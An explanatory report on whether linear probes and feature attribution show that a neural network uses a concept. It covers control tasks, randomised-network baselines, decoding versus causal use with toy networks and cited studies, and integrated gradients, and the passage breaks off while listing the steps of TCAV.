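# Whether probing and feature attribution show that a model's computation uses a concept

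## What is a probe, what is feature attribution, and what does using a concept mean?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true, from the numbers a trained neural network computes on the way to its output. Feature attribution scores each part of the input, or of the network's internal state, by how much it contributed to a particular output. Researchers use both methods to argue that a network uses a concept, for example that a language model distinguishes true claims from false ones, or that a network trained on the move lists of a board game tracks the pieces. But a concept can be easy to read from a network's internal numbers even if nothing the network computes afterwards depends on it.

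### Activations and concepts

A neural network computes in layers. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer takes in these lists and produces new ones, and the last layer's numbers determine which token comes next. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. Researchers choose a layer and treat its activations as a vector, written h, which they either take at one token position, often the last, or average over all positions.

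Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a running total in transformers to which every layer adds its own result, so h at layer 20 is the initial vector plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have contributed. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it. This matters for probing because a vector from deep in the network can contain information left over from earlier layers that no further step needs.

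In this report, a concept is a property that a person can name and label in data. We treat it as a variable c with a fixed set of values. For example, a sentence is true or false, a grammatical subject is singular or plural, and a square on a board is empty, black or white. Barez and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as any reusable unit of information, which may have no natural human description. A probe cannot find concepts without such a description, because nobody can write the labels. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call probing "concept-based" because the researcher proposes a concept and then looks for something in the network that corresponds to it. They contrast this with reverse engineering, which starts by breaking the network into parts and then tries to find out what each part does.

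### Linear probes

Take a concept with two values, true and false. A linear probe has one weight for each entry of h, collected in a vector w, and one extra number b. It predicts

c = true if w·h + b > 0, and c = false otherwise,

where w·h is the sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … over all entries. Suppose a toy layer has only two activations and h = (2, −1). With w = (1, 3) and b = 0.5, the score is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the prediction is "false". Geometrically, w picks out a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far h lies along that direction. Moving h at right angles to w leaves the prediction exactly as it was.

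To train a probe, the researcher freezes the network, runs it on labelled inputs, stores each h with its label, and fits w and b to the pairs. The fitting usually uses logistic regression, which turns the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A cruder method sets w to the average activation over the true sentences minus the average over the false ones. Training changes only the probe, so its success can come from what h already contained, from what the probe learned from the labelled examples, or from both.

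The second source is why researchers score probes on data not used to fit them. A layer can have thousands of activations, and a linear probe with more weights than examples can fit almost any labelling, including a random one. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), which examines Japanese–English models, uses a typical design. It fits a logistic regression on 70% of the examples, tests it on the remaining 30%, and averages the results over five random seeds. Its score is balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on each class, so a probe that always predicts "true" gets 50% however unbalanced the classes are. Another common score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

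A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real concept. If a probe reaches 95% on the concept and 90% on the random labels, most of its success reflects its capacity to fit even random labels. A concept is decodable when a probe predicts it from activations better than a stated baseline of this sort.

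Even a perfect AUROC does not show what a probe's score tracks. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, proves this in two lines. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let N be the same for the food. Compare the score T with the mixed score T + 0.5N. Under the mixed score, every review that praises the service gets at least 1 and every other review gets at most 0.5, so both scores rank the reviews perfectly by service and have an AUROC of 1. But the mixed score also changes when only the opinion of the food changes. Klein found the same problem in probes trained on one 7-billion-parameter model, using reviews in which the two opinions usually agreed. The probes had statistically equivalent accuracy, but reversing only the opinion of the food shifted their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two classes. These results concern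 what the probe's score tracks in the text. They don't establish what the model computes with that information, as Klein points out.

### Feature attribution and sparse autoencoder features

Attribution usually concerns one output, whereas a probe summarises many inputs. Sharkey and colleagues say attribution became popular because, as networks grew, it became more urgent to know why a model had made a particular decision. The oldest and most familiar attribution methods give scores to parts of the input. For an image classifier, a saliency map estimates how sensitive the output is to each pixel. For a text classifier that has classified "the food was not good" as negative, an attribution method might give high scores to "not" and "good".

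Those scores don't identify a concept. They could come from a network that works out the negation or from one that has only learned to treat the word "not" as a negative signal. Barez and colleagues note that, in general, input attribution shows which parts of the input matter but not how the network processes them.

The same methods can assign scores to internal features, which are single neurons or directions in the space of activations. Researchers then label these features with concepts. For a claim such as "the concept of negation contributed to this output" to be justified, the score must correctly measure the feature's contribution, and the label must correctly describe the feature.

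Single neurons make poor candidates for labels, since many respond to several things that look unrelated to a human observer. One proposed explanation is that networks encode more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons at once. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-scale network that learns a long list of directions v₁, v₂, … , usually several times as many as h has entries, and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum:

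h ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + z₃v₃ + …

A sparse autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction of h and penalises large weights z, so only a few weights are nonzero for any given input. Each direction, with its weight, is a sparse autoencoder feature. The training uses no labels. A person or a language model names each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which its weight is highest. Unlike a probe, which starts from a concept and finds a direction, a sparse autoencoder finds the directions first, and the concepts are interpretations of them.

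Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of "feature", so a direction counts as a feature of truth only if changing it would change the model's truth-related behaviour. Sparse autoencoders don't guarantee that the directions they extract meet this definition, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may be non-causal. Calling one of these directions "the truth feature" can therefore assume the causal relevance that needs to be shown.

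### Four claims about an internal state

"Layer 15 represents whether the sentence is true" sounds like one claim. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, find four different things that people might mean by a sentence like this:

- The internal state carries information about the concept, meaning that the two are statistically dependent.
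- The information is useful, because it bears on the system's task or goals.
- The information is in a usable format, so that later processing could extract it.
- Later processing actually uses the state, which has a causal effect on what happens next.

Usefulness, ease of extraction and effect on behavior are separate properties of the information in a brain state. Baker and colleagues imagine a rat in a maze with food at the end. Its brain might carry detailed, easily extracted information about the texture of the walls that is useless for finding the food. That information would become useful if the rat decided to climb out, so usefulness depends on how one describes the task. In contrast, the signals leaving the retina contain the very useful information that the object ahead is a cat, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. Information could also be both useful and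 easy to extract but have no effect on anything the animal does.

A successful linear probe shows that h contains information about the concept, meaning that the two are statistically dependent, and that the information is in a format that a weighted sum can recover. Linear probes are a sensible test of format because the components of a transformer layer also begin by taking weighted sums of h, so the next layer could in principle extract whatever a linear probe can. The choice of decoder is still an assumption. A sufficiently powerful decoder could recover the cat from the retina, and a failed linear probe does not rule out that h contains the information in another form. The researcher mostly settles usefulness beforehand, by deciding which concept is worth probing for.

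Baker and colleagues then sort existing research into three levels. At Level 1, representation as information, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This standard is easy to meet. Processing can preserve or destroy information about the input but can't add any, so by this standard no layer of a language model represents the input better than the original text does.

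Level 2, representation as usable, also requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals, in an accessible format, or both. At this level, layers can contribute by making hard-to-extract information easy to extract. Baker and colleagues give linear decoding as a standard example of Level 2 work. They say explicitly that it cannot establish whether the system uses what the decoder finds, but that it supports accounts of how a system could perform its task.

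Level 3, representation as used, concerns how the system actually performs the task. Suppose someone watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many states of the nervous system carry information about the motion of particular clusters of dots, all of which could be relevant to the judgement. Only some of those states help cause the judgement, and only those count as representations of motion direction at Level 3.

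Baker and colleagues insist that the levels serve different research aims and that the later ones are no more correct than the earlier ones. An engineer who wants to adapt an existing model to a new task needs information in a usable format, whether or not the original model relied on it. Someone who wants to explain why a model gave a particular answer needs to know whether the model relied on that information. The claim "layer 15 represents truth" can therefore be correct at Level 2, based on a good probe, but have no support at Level 3. Problems arise when researchers use evidence from one level to draw conclusions at another. In an informal sticker poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they think about representations and at which level they publish. Some said they think at a higher level than they publish, and nobody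 said the reverse. The poll is weak evidence, but it fits a familiar pattern in which researchers collect data about decoding and then discuss what the system does.

### What "used" means

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe a simple way a network could encode a fact without using it. In their example, the activations at some layer consist of two blocks. The first contains a clean, linearly decodable record of some fact about the world, but all later computation depends only on the second. A probe on the whole layer will find the record and score well, even though altering the record would not change any later computation.

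Their contrasting example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track whether the review was positive or negative. The researchers then fixed that neuron's value while the network generated text. At zero the continuations came out negative, and at one they came out positive, according to human judges. (Li and colleagues mention that a later paper questioned how much the neuron matters for prediction.)

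The difference between the two cases lies in what would happen under a change, and this gives a definition. A network uses a concept when changing the internal state that carries it, and nothing else, would change later computation in the way the concept predicts. Li and colleagues have a formal counterpart. Let g(h) be the value of the concept decoded from h, let r(h) be the output that the rest of the network computes from h, and let a pick out some aspect of that output, such as its sentiment. The concept has a causal role if there is a function φ such that, at least approximately,

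a(r(h)) = φ(g(h)).

The decoded value is enough to predict that aspect of the output, but it need not determine the whole output. For example, the sentiment neuron determines the tone but not the next character.

If the equation is tested only on ordinary inputs, it can hold for a block that the model doesn't use. Suppose that the unused block and the used block in the earlier example both record the sentiment of the review. The two records agree on every ordinary review, so the value decoded from the unused block predicts the tone of the output perfectly, even though that block has no effect on the output. Only an activation vector in which the two records disagree would reveal this, and ordinary inputs may never produce one. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing the equation on activations outside the set that real inputs generate. The example also explains why the definition says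 "and nothing else", because a change to both blocks at once would shift the output and make the unused block appear to be used. A model may use one copy of a concept and not another, so a claim of use has to be about a particular state.

The words "in the way the concept predicts" are needed because damage to almost any part of a system will disturb its behaviour. Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog's optic tectum, a midbrain region that responds to small dark moving spots and drives the snap at prey. Its causal role is well established, though researchers still dispute whether the content of its state is closer to "food" or to "small moving object". A stroke there might also affect the snapping, but not because the damaged state meant anything about prey. So if a network uses a concept of truth, switching its value from true to false should make the network go on as though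 the sentence were false, not just make its output worse.

The definition also counts it as use when a state affects later layers or a memory without changing the output on that occasion. Li and colleagues allow for local use, where a concept plays a causal role on some kinds of input but not others, and they suspect that this is the most anyone will find in general-purpose models.

The definition depends on what would happen if a state were changed, so the direct test is to change it. Experimenters remove a state (ablation) or replace it with the state from another input (patching), then let the network continue running. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, conclude from their work on a truth probe that showing use requires intervention, because the internal features that align best with a probe's direction need not be the ones the model relies on. But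 interventions can go wrong too, and much published evidence consists of probe accuracies and attribution scores with no intervention. What evidence, then, would show that a decodable concept is also used?

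## Why can a concept be decoded from a model that does not use it?

A probe takes only activations as input, but whether a network uses a concept also depends on the weights of its later layers. A network small enough to check by hand shows how accurately a probe can decode a concept that the network does not use.

### A network with two hidden units

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is either +1 or −1. Its hidden layer copies them, so h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and its output is

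y = 2·h₁.

A linear probe with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 predicts x₂ from the hidden layer with 100% accuracy. But flipping the sign of h₂ never changes y, because y doesn't depend on h₂. The network uses only x₁, even though both x₁ and x₂ can be decoded perfectly.

Now take a second network with the same hidden layer and the output y = 2·h₂. It uses x₂ and ignores x₁. The two networks have identical hidden activations for every input, so any probe of that layer gives the same result on both. Better controls can rule out particular explanations of a high probe score, but no analysis of these activations alone could tell the two networks apart.

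A probe can also decode a concept from a feature that is correlated with it. Suppose x₂ equals x₁ in 90% of the examples. A probe given only h₁ can then predict x₂ with 90% accuracy by outputting h₁. A researcher who mistook h₁ for the network's representation of x₂ might flip h₁, see the first network's output change, and wrongly conclude that the network uses x₂.

A model can also use a concept that a linear probe cannot fully decode. Suppose the next layer multiplies the two hidden units, so that y = h₁·h₂. The output is +1 when the inputs agree and −1 when they differ. Flipping one hidden unit flips the output, and flipping both leaves it unchanged, as we would expect if the model uses the concept "the inputs agree". To classify (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) as "agree", a linear probe on the hidden layer needs w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, which together give b > 0. To classify the other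 two combinations as "differ", it needs w₁ − w₂ + b ≤ 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which together give b ≤ 0. A linear probe must therefore get at least one of the four combinations wrong, so its accuracy is at most 75% if they are equally common. A probe with its own hidden layer could get all four right, but it could do so by computing the product itself.

### Information left over from the input

In the first network, the hidden layer passes x₂ on, but nothing after it uses x₂. Real networks can carry a lot of unused information like this, especially transformers, because of their running total.

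In an early demonstration, *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) compared networks that could benefit from a concept with networks that could not. They trained sentence encoders on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For some encoders, they kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of 393,000. Verb tense couldn't help these encoders choose between answers because it never varied. They trained the other encoders on an equally large sample of the full data, in which tense did vary. Then they froze all the encoders and trained probes to predict whether new sentences were in the past or present tense.

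The probes did about equally well whether or not the property had varied in the encoder's training data. For an encoder that averaged its word-level states, accuracy on tense was 82.9% when tense had varied and 82.8% when it had not, with chance at 50%. Ravichander and colleagues also tested three other encoders and two other properties, whether the subject was singular or plural and whether the object was. The largest gap across all twelve comparisons was 2.6 percentage points. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising particular verbs or nouns, because the words that carried the property in their training data did not appear in their test data.

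Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words at the network's input, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the averaging encoder's score on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, and encoders with embeddings trained from scratch still retained properties that their task did not require.

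The experiment used small networks of a kind that transformers have since replaced. It also didn't change the tense information inside the encoders, so it doesn't prove that the past-tense encoders ignored it. But it does show that we should expect a probe accuracy of around 80% even when training gave the network no reason to use the concept, so that accuracy is very weak evidence of use.

One way to test whether a probe's score reflects use of the concept is to train a comparison network on a task that doesn't require the concept and see whether the score drops. This works for narrow tasks. It is much harder for language models, because nearly any property of text could help a model predict arbitrary text, and retraining a large model is expensive.

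Researchers can at least compare how well a probe decodes a concept with how much the model's training objective depends on the directions the probe uses. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, made this comparison at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models, open language models with published intermediate versions. They measured what share of the prediction error's sensitivity to h lay along the probe's directions. For concepts such as part of speech, this share peaked early in training and then declined, while probe performance mostly kept rising or levelled off. So a rising probe score evidently does not mean that the model's predictions are becoming more sensitive to what the probe reads. The finished models may well still use these concepts, though, because the share usually stayed above its control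 level.

### Correlated labels

Natural data contain many correlations like the 90% agreement between x₁ and x₂. Many English words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for "noun" or "verb" may detect individual words rather than their category. In Klein's restaurant reviews, opinions of the food and the service were also correlated, so a probe for opinions of the service picked up opinions of the food.

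Holding a correlated property fixed can test whether a probe relies on it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trains control probes on true labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. All 50 real probes outscored their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position doesn't fully explain their success. Some other correlate might, since this kind of control only addresses correlates that someone has thought of.

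An encoding probe handles several correlates at once by reversing the direction of prediction: it predicts activations from a set of concepts. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, fit a linear regression from features such as word meaning, syntax and speaker identity to the activation vector h, and measure the fraction of h's variance that the regression fails to explain:

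unexplained variance = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R².

They then remove one group of features and fit the regression again. The increase in unexplained variance is what that group contributes beyond the others. In BERT, an early transformer trained on text, removing the syntactic features increased the unexplained variance even with the features for individual words still included. So the correlation between words and grammar does not fully explain the syntax that probes find in BERT, at least to the extent that these features capture the words.

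Probe accuracy can also mislead when comparing how much two concepts contribute to a model's activations. In one speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%, yet the method showed that phonetic features contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did. Shen and colleagues also examined a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers. Probes could still decode speech sounds from its top layers, but phonetic features explained almost none of the variance there.

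A concept can still explain variance in a hidden layer without the model using it, and Shen and colleagues say that their method is observational. In the toy network, when x₁ and x₂ are independent, the two together explain all of the variance in the hidden layer, and dropping either one leaves half of it unexplained. The encoding probe therefore assigns the same contribution to both inputs, although the output depends on only one of them. The results also depend on the choice of features, because a rich, high-dimensional description of one concept can explain more variance than a crude description of another.

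### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the representation h preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe can learn any task from it, given enough data. We could then learn little from the probe's accuracy about how the network organises the information.

To address this, they compare a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task that has random labels. In their main example, the real task is to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they give each word in the vocabulary a random tag and use it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its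 tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

Hewitt and Liang applied this to the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the large probe with a hidden layer learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Shrinking the hidden layer recovered much of the selectivity, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, mostly did not help.

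Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's second layer were 0.6 points less accurate than those on the first, but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which would help a probe memorise.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task doesn't resemble a language task. A real tagger has to decide from context whether "love" is a noun or a verb, but in the control task "love" always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. A gap between the scores on the two tasks may partly reflect how different the tasks are.

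*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a related problem when testing a method that gives the model the probing task as a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The paper attributes the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that activations can't encode random labels and any success on them must therefore come from the probe. But the random tags depend on word identity, which activations usually do encode.

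Others have tried to measure a probe's contribution more directly. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed judging probes by how easily they extract the concept, measured by the length of the description needed to convey the labels. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends treating accuracy and complexity as a trade-off, because a researcher can get a good result on accuracy alone with a very large probe, or on simplicity alone with a probe that always gives the same answer.

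All of these measures give better evidence of how accessible a concept is, but not of whether the model uses it. In the first toy network, the simplest possible probe, with a single nonzero weight, predicts x₂ without error, even though the network does not use x₂ to compute its output.

### Structure present before training

A probe can decode a concept even from a network that has never been trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a BERT model with random weights. A simple probe could use the model's activations on 300 film reviews to predict whether a review was positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy. Random layers preserve enough information about the input for a probe to learn to recognise words such as "terrible".

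The paper proposes random networks as a baseline. The researcher runs the whole probing procedure on the trained network and on B copies with randomised weights. If k of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If 7 of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, p = 8/101, or about 0.08. The smallest possible p-value with 100 copies is about 0.01.

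The test removed one apparent finding about the real BERT and weakened another. Probes for sentiment in film reviews did far better than random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the 100 randomised ones at any layer, although the later layers were trending upwards. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers stayed above the randomised baseline. A third experiment probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of named places. Its randomised copies kept the trained word embeddings and scrambled only the later layers. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the scrambled layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end the difference from the scrambled copies was statistically clear. The model therefore adds some geographical structure,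 but a large part of what the probe finds is already in the vectors for the place names.

Passing this test shows that training made a concept easier to decode, but the network may still not use it, since Ravichander and colleagues found that training can leave behind information the task doesn't need. A network can also fail the test on a concept it does use. Suppose the toy network's hidden layer had random weights instead of copying the inputs. Each hidden unit would be a random mixture of x₁ and x₂, and a linear probe could almost always recover both perfectly. Probing the trained network for x₁, which it uses, could then give no better accuracy than probing the random ones. The paper makes a similar point about grammar in BERT: a layer that fails the test may still contain plenty of grammatical information that was available from the start.

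*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also separates four ways in which an interpretation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the random seed or the sample of data, or the analysis lacks a correction for testing many hypotheses at once.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
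- A mismatch between measurement and claim, for example when someone reports that a concept is linearly decodable as evidence that the network computes it.

The randomised BERT illustrates both estimation error and the mismatch. Better statistics can reduce estimation error, and baselines such as randomised networks help with the mismatch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem, and the two toy networks with the same hidden layer show that problem in isolation. "The network uses x₁" and "the network uses x₂" fit the hidden activations equally well, so more data of the same kind would not help to decide between them.

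### Decodability and use in the same network

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) measured both what can be decoded from a model and what affects its predictions, using the same model for both. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, which it learned to do with 100% accuracy. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps one vector, or token, for each patch. It also has a CLS token, which gathers information from the whole image, and the model uses this token to make its prediction. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens at each of the 12 layers. They also replaced tokens from one image with tokens from another to see whether the predicted count changed.

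In the final layers, probes on the tokens for patches that contained objects recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens had no effect on the prediction. The count had spread to these tokens, but it was leftover information, because by then nothing the CLS token received from them affected the answer.

In the middle layers, by contrast, linear probes could decode the count from a shape's token only weakly, but the token still affected the model's answer. One image contained shapes A and B, and another contained only A, but the patch containing A looked the same in both. When Huang and Chang moved A's middle-layer token from the two-shape image into the one-shape image, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2, and the opposite swap changed it from 2 to 1. The token evidently carried information about the rest of the image that the model used.

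The token probably carried a rough or partial signal rather than an exact count, and later layers seem to combine that signal with others. When the source image had three shapes and the target had one, moving the shared shape's token raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. A partial signal would also be consistent with the weak probe score. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern across 20 image pairs, but all of this evidence comes from one model on artificial images, and they call their account of how the count travels between tokens preliminary.

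Probes could read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Later layers may still have been writing information from the object tokens into the CLS token, which would overwrite the patched value. If so, the count in the CLS token at the middle layers could be decoded but did not determine the answer.

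A similar gap between decoding and use appears in BAGEL, a much larger model that can both interpret and generate images. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that a probe along one direction associated with interpreting images reached an accuracy of 0.73, well above the accuracy for random directions. Removing that direction, however, did not selectively damage the model's spatial reasoning. They think the spatial information is spread over many directions and entangled with more general abilities, so this is evidence about that direction and not about spatial information as a whole.

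### What a failed probe shows

If a state contained no information about a concept, the network could not use that state to carry it. But a failed probe shows only that one kind of decoder, trained on a certain amount of data, did not find the concept at one place in the network. The information could still be there. In the toy network, no linear probe can decode the product, even though the next layer computes it.

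A probe can also fail on a model that is good at the task. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave the language model Gemma-4-31B text descriptions of small branching worlds. The model had to choose action A or B, each of which led through several named states to a reward. It chose correctly in all 60 two-step worlds in a competence check and in 48 of 60 four-step worlds. Sion tested whether the model's activations just before the answer contained the path it was about to reject. The probe had to identify the second state on that path from six candidates, and it scored only if it was right in both of two related worlds. Guessing would succeed about 2.8% of the time.

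Sion held back 293 pairs of worlds for a preregistered test. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of them, while a baseline that used only a few features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%. The probe's low score is almost no evidence that the model does not represent paths it rejects, because the probe itself was faulty. Sion found that it couldn't reliably identify even states that were printed in the prompt and lay on the chosen path. The candidate names were arbitrary labels, and the probe represented them by their word embeddings, taken out of context.

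Sion then represented each candidate by the activation where its name appeared in the prompt. The new probe identified the rejected state in up to 82% of individual worlds. This result was also ambiguous because only two states were possible at the second step, one on each path, so a probe that identified the chosen state could find the other by elimination. A control that used elimination was right in 81.8% of pairs, compared with 68.8% for the probe.

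A third design removed the shortcut. In each pair of worlds, the model's choice and the activations for the two candidate names were identical, but a change later in the prompt switched which of the two rejected states led to a reward. Sion also required the probe to pass positive controls, which are tests on information that should be present. The probe identified the first state on the chosen path from among twelve candidates 88.6% of the time, above the required 80%. On the rejected path it was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (p = 0.18).

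This null result is much stronger evidence than the original one because the probe had been shown to work on similar information. The result makes it less likely that the rejected continuation was easy to decode at that layer just before the answer. It doesn't rule out a weak signal, a format this probe couldn't decode, or information stored at another position. In fact, when the differing lines came early enough in the prompt that the activations for the candidate names could reflect them, accuracy on the rejected path rose to 70.3%.

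## Can feature attribution show that a concept was used?

Unlike probes, attribution methods take the later layers into account. For the toy networks with outputs 2·h₁ and 2·h₂, the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden layer is (2, 0) for the first and (0, 2) for the second, which correctly identifies the input each network uses. Attribution is this easy here because both networks are linear. In a nonlinear network, two attribution methods can give different scores for the same output because they compare that output with different alternatives.

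### What the scores measure

The gradient of an output F with respect to an input xᵢ, written ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which F changes when xᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. If the gradient is 3, raising xᵢ by 0.01 raises F by about 0.03. To estimate how much an input or internal unit contributes to F, researchers often multiply the gradient by the input's value or the unit's activation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this to linear models, where practitioners multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature. For F = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 50, the products are 3 and 5, so the second input contributes more even though F is much less sensitive to it.

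Both scores can miss an input that plainly matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

If a model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and so is the gradient times the input. Yet changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) describes this problem, called gradient saturation, as a well-known weakness of both attribution methods.

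Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a solution. The researcher picks a baseline input x′ and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of 0, the line in the example runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this average by 2 − 0 gives a score of 1, which equals the difference between the outputs at x = 2 and x = 0. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

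The score depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1, the score is 0, because y is 1 at both ends of the line. With a baseline of −1, it is 2, because y is −1 at that baseline. The network and the input are the same in all three cases, but each score compares the output with the output at a different baseline, so "the input contributed 1" is incomplete unless the baseline is given. The gradient measures something else, the effect of a small change in the input.

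Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for images and a vector of zeros for text, both of which stand for the absence of the input. Such a baseline is harder to justify for concepts because the alternative to "true", for example, is "false", and a vector of zeros may represent neither.

When there are several inputs, a method also has to divide the credit among them. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by switching the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. Each input gets the change in output that its switch causes, averaged over all possible orders.

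Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients and Shapley values on F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. x₁ is always the smaller of the two along this line, so it gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Shapley values are computed by switching x₁ and x₂ from their baseline values to their input values one at a time. The first switch has no effect, because the other variable is still 0, and the second raises the output to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each variable 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

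We can't read directly from either division what would happen if one input changed. Resetting x₂ from 3 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, even though integrated gradients gives x₂ no credit, but lowering x₂ only to 2.9 would leave the output unchanged. Whether the network "used" x₂ on this input depends on which change we mean.

### From inputs to concepts

Integrated gradients gives input features the same scores in any two networks that produce the same output for every input, however the networks work inside. Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a requirement, because credit for an output should not depend on implementation details. But whether a network uses an internal concept, such as negation, does depend on those details.

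Researchers therefore also compute scores for internal states, by treating the rest of the network as a function r(h) of the activations. An influential example is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The steps are:

1. Collect images with stripes and a set of random images, and run the network on both.
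2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations at one layer. Its weights give a direction v, the concept activation vector for stripes.
3. For each zebra image, compute v·∇r(h), the rate at which the network's zebra score rises as h moves in the direction v.
4. Report the share of zebra images for which this rate is positive, and compare it with the share for vectors trained on random sets of images.

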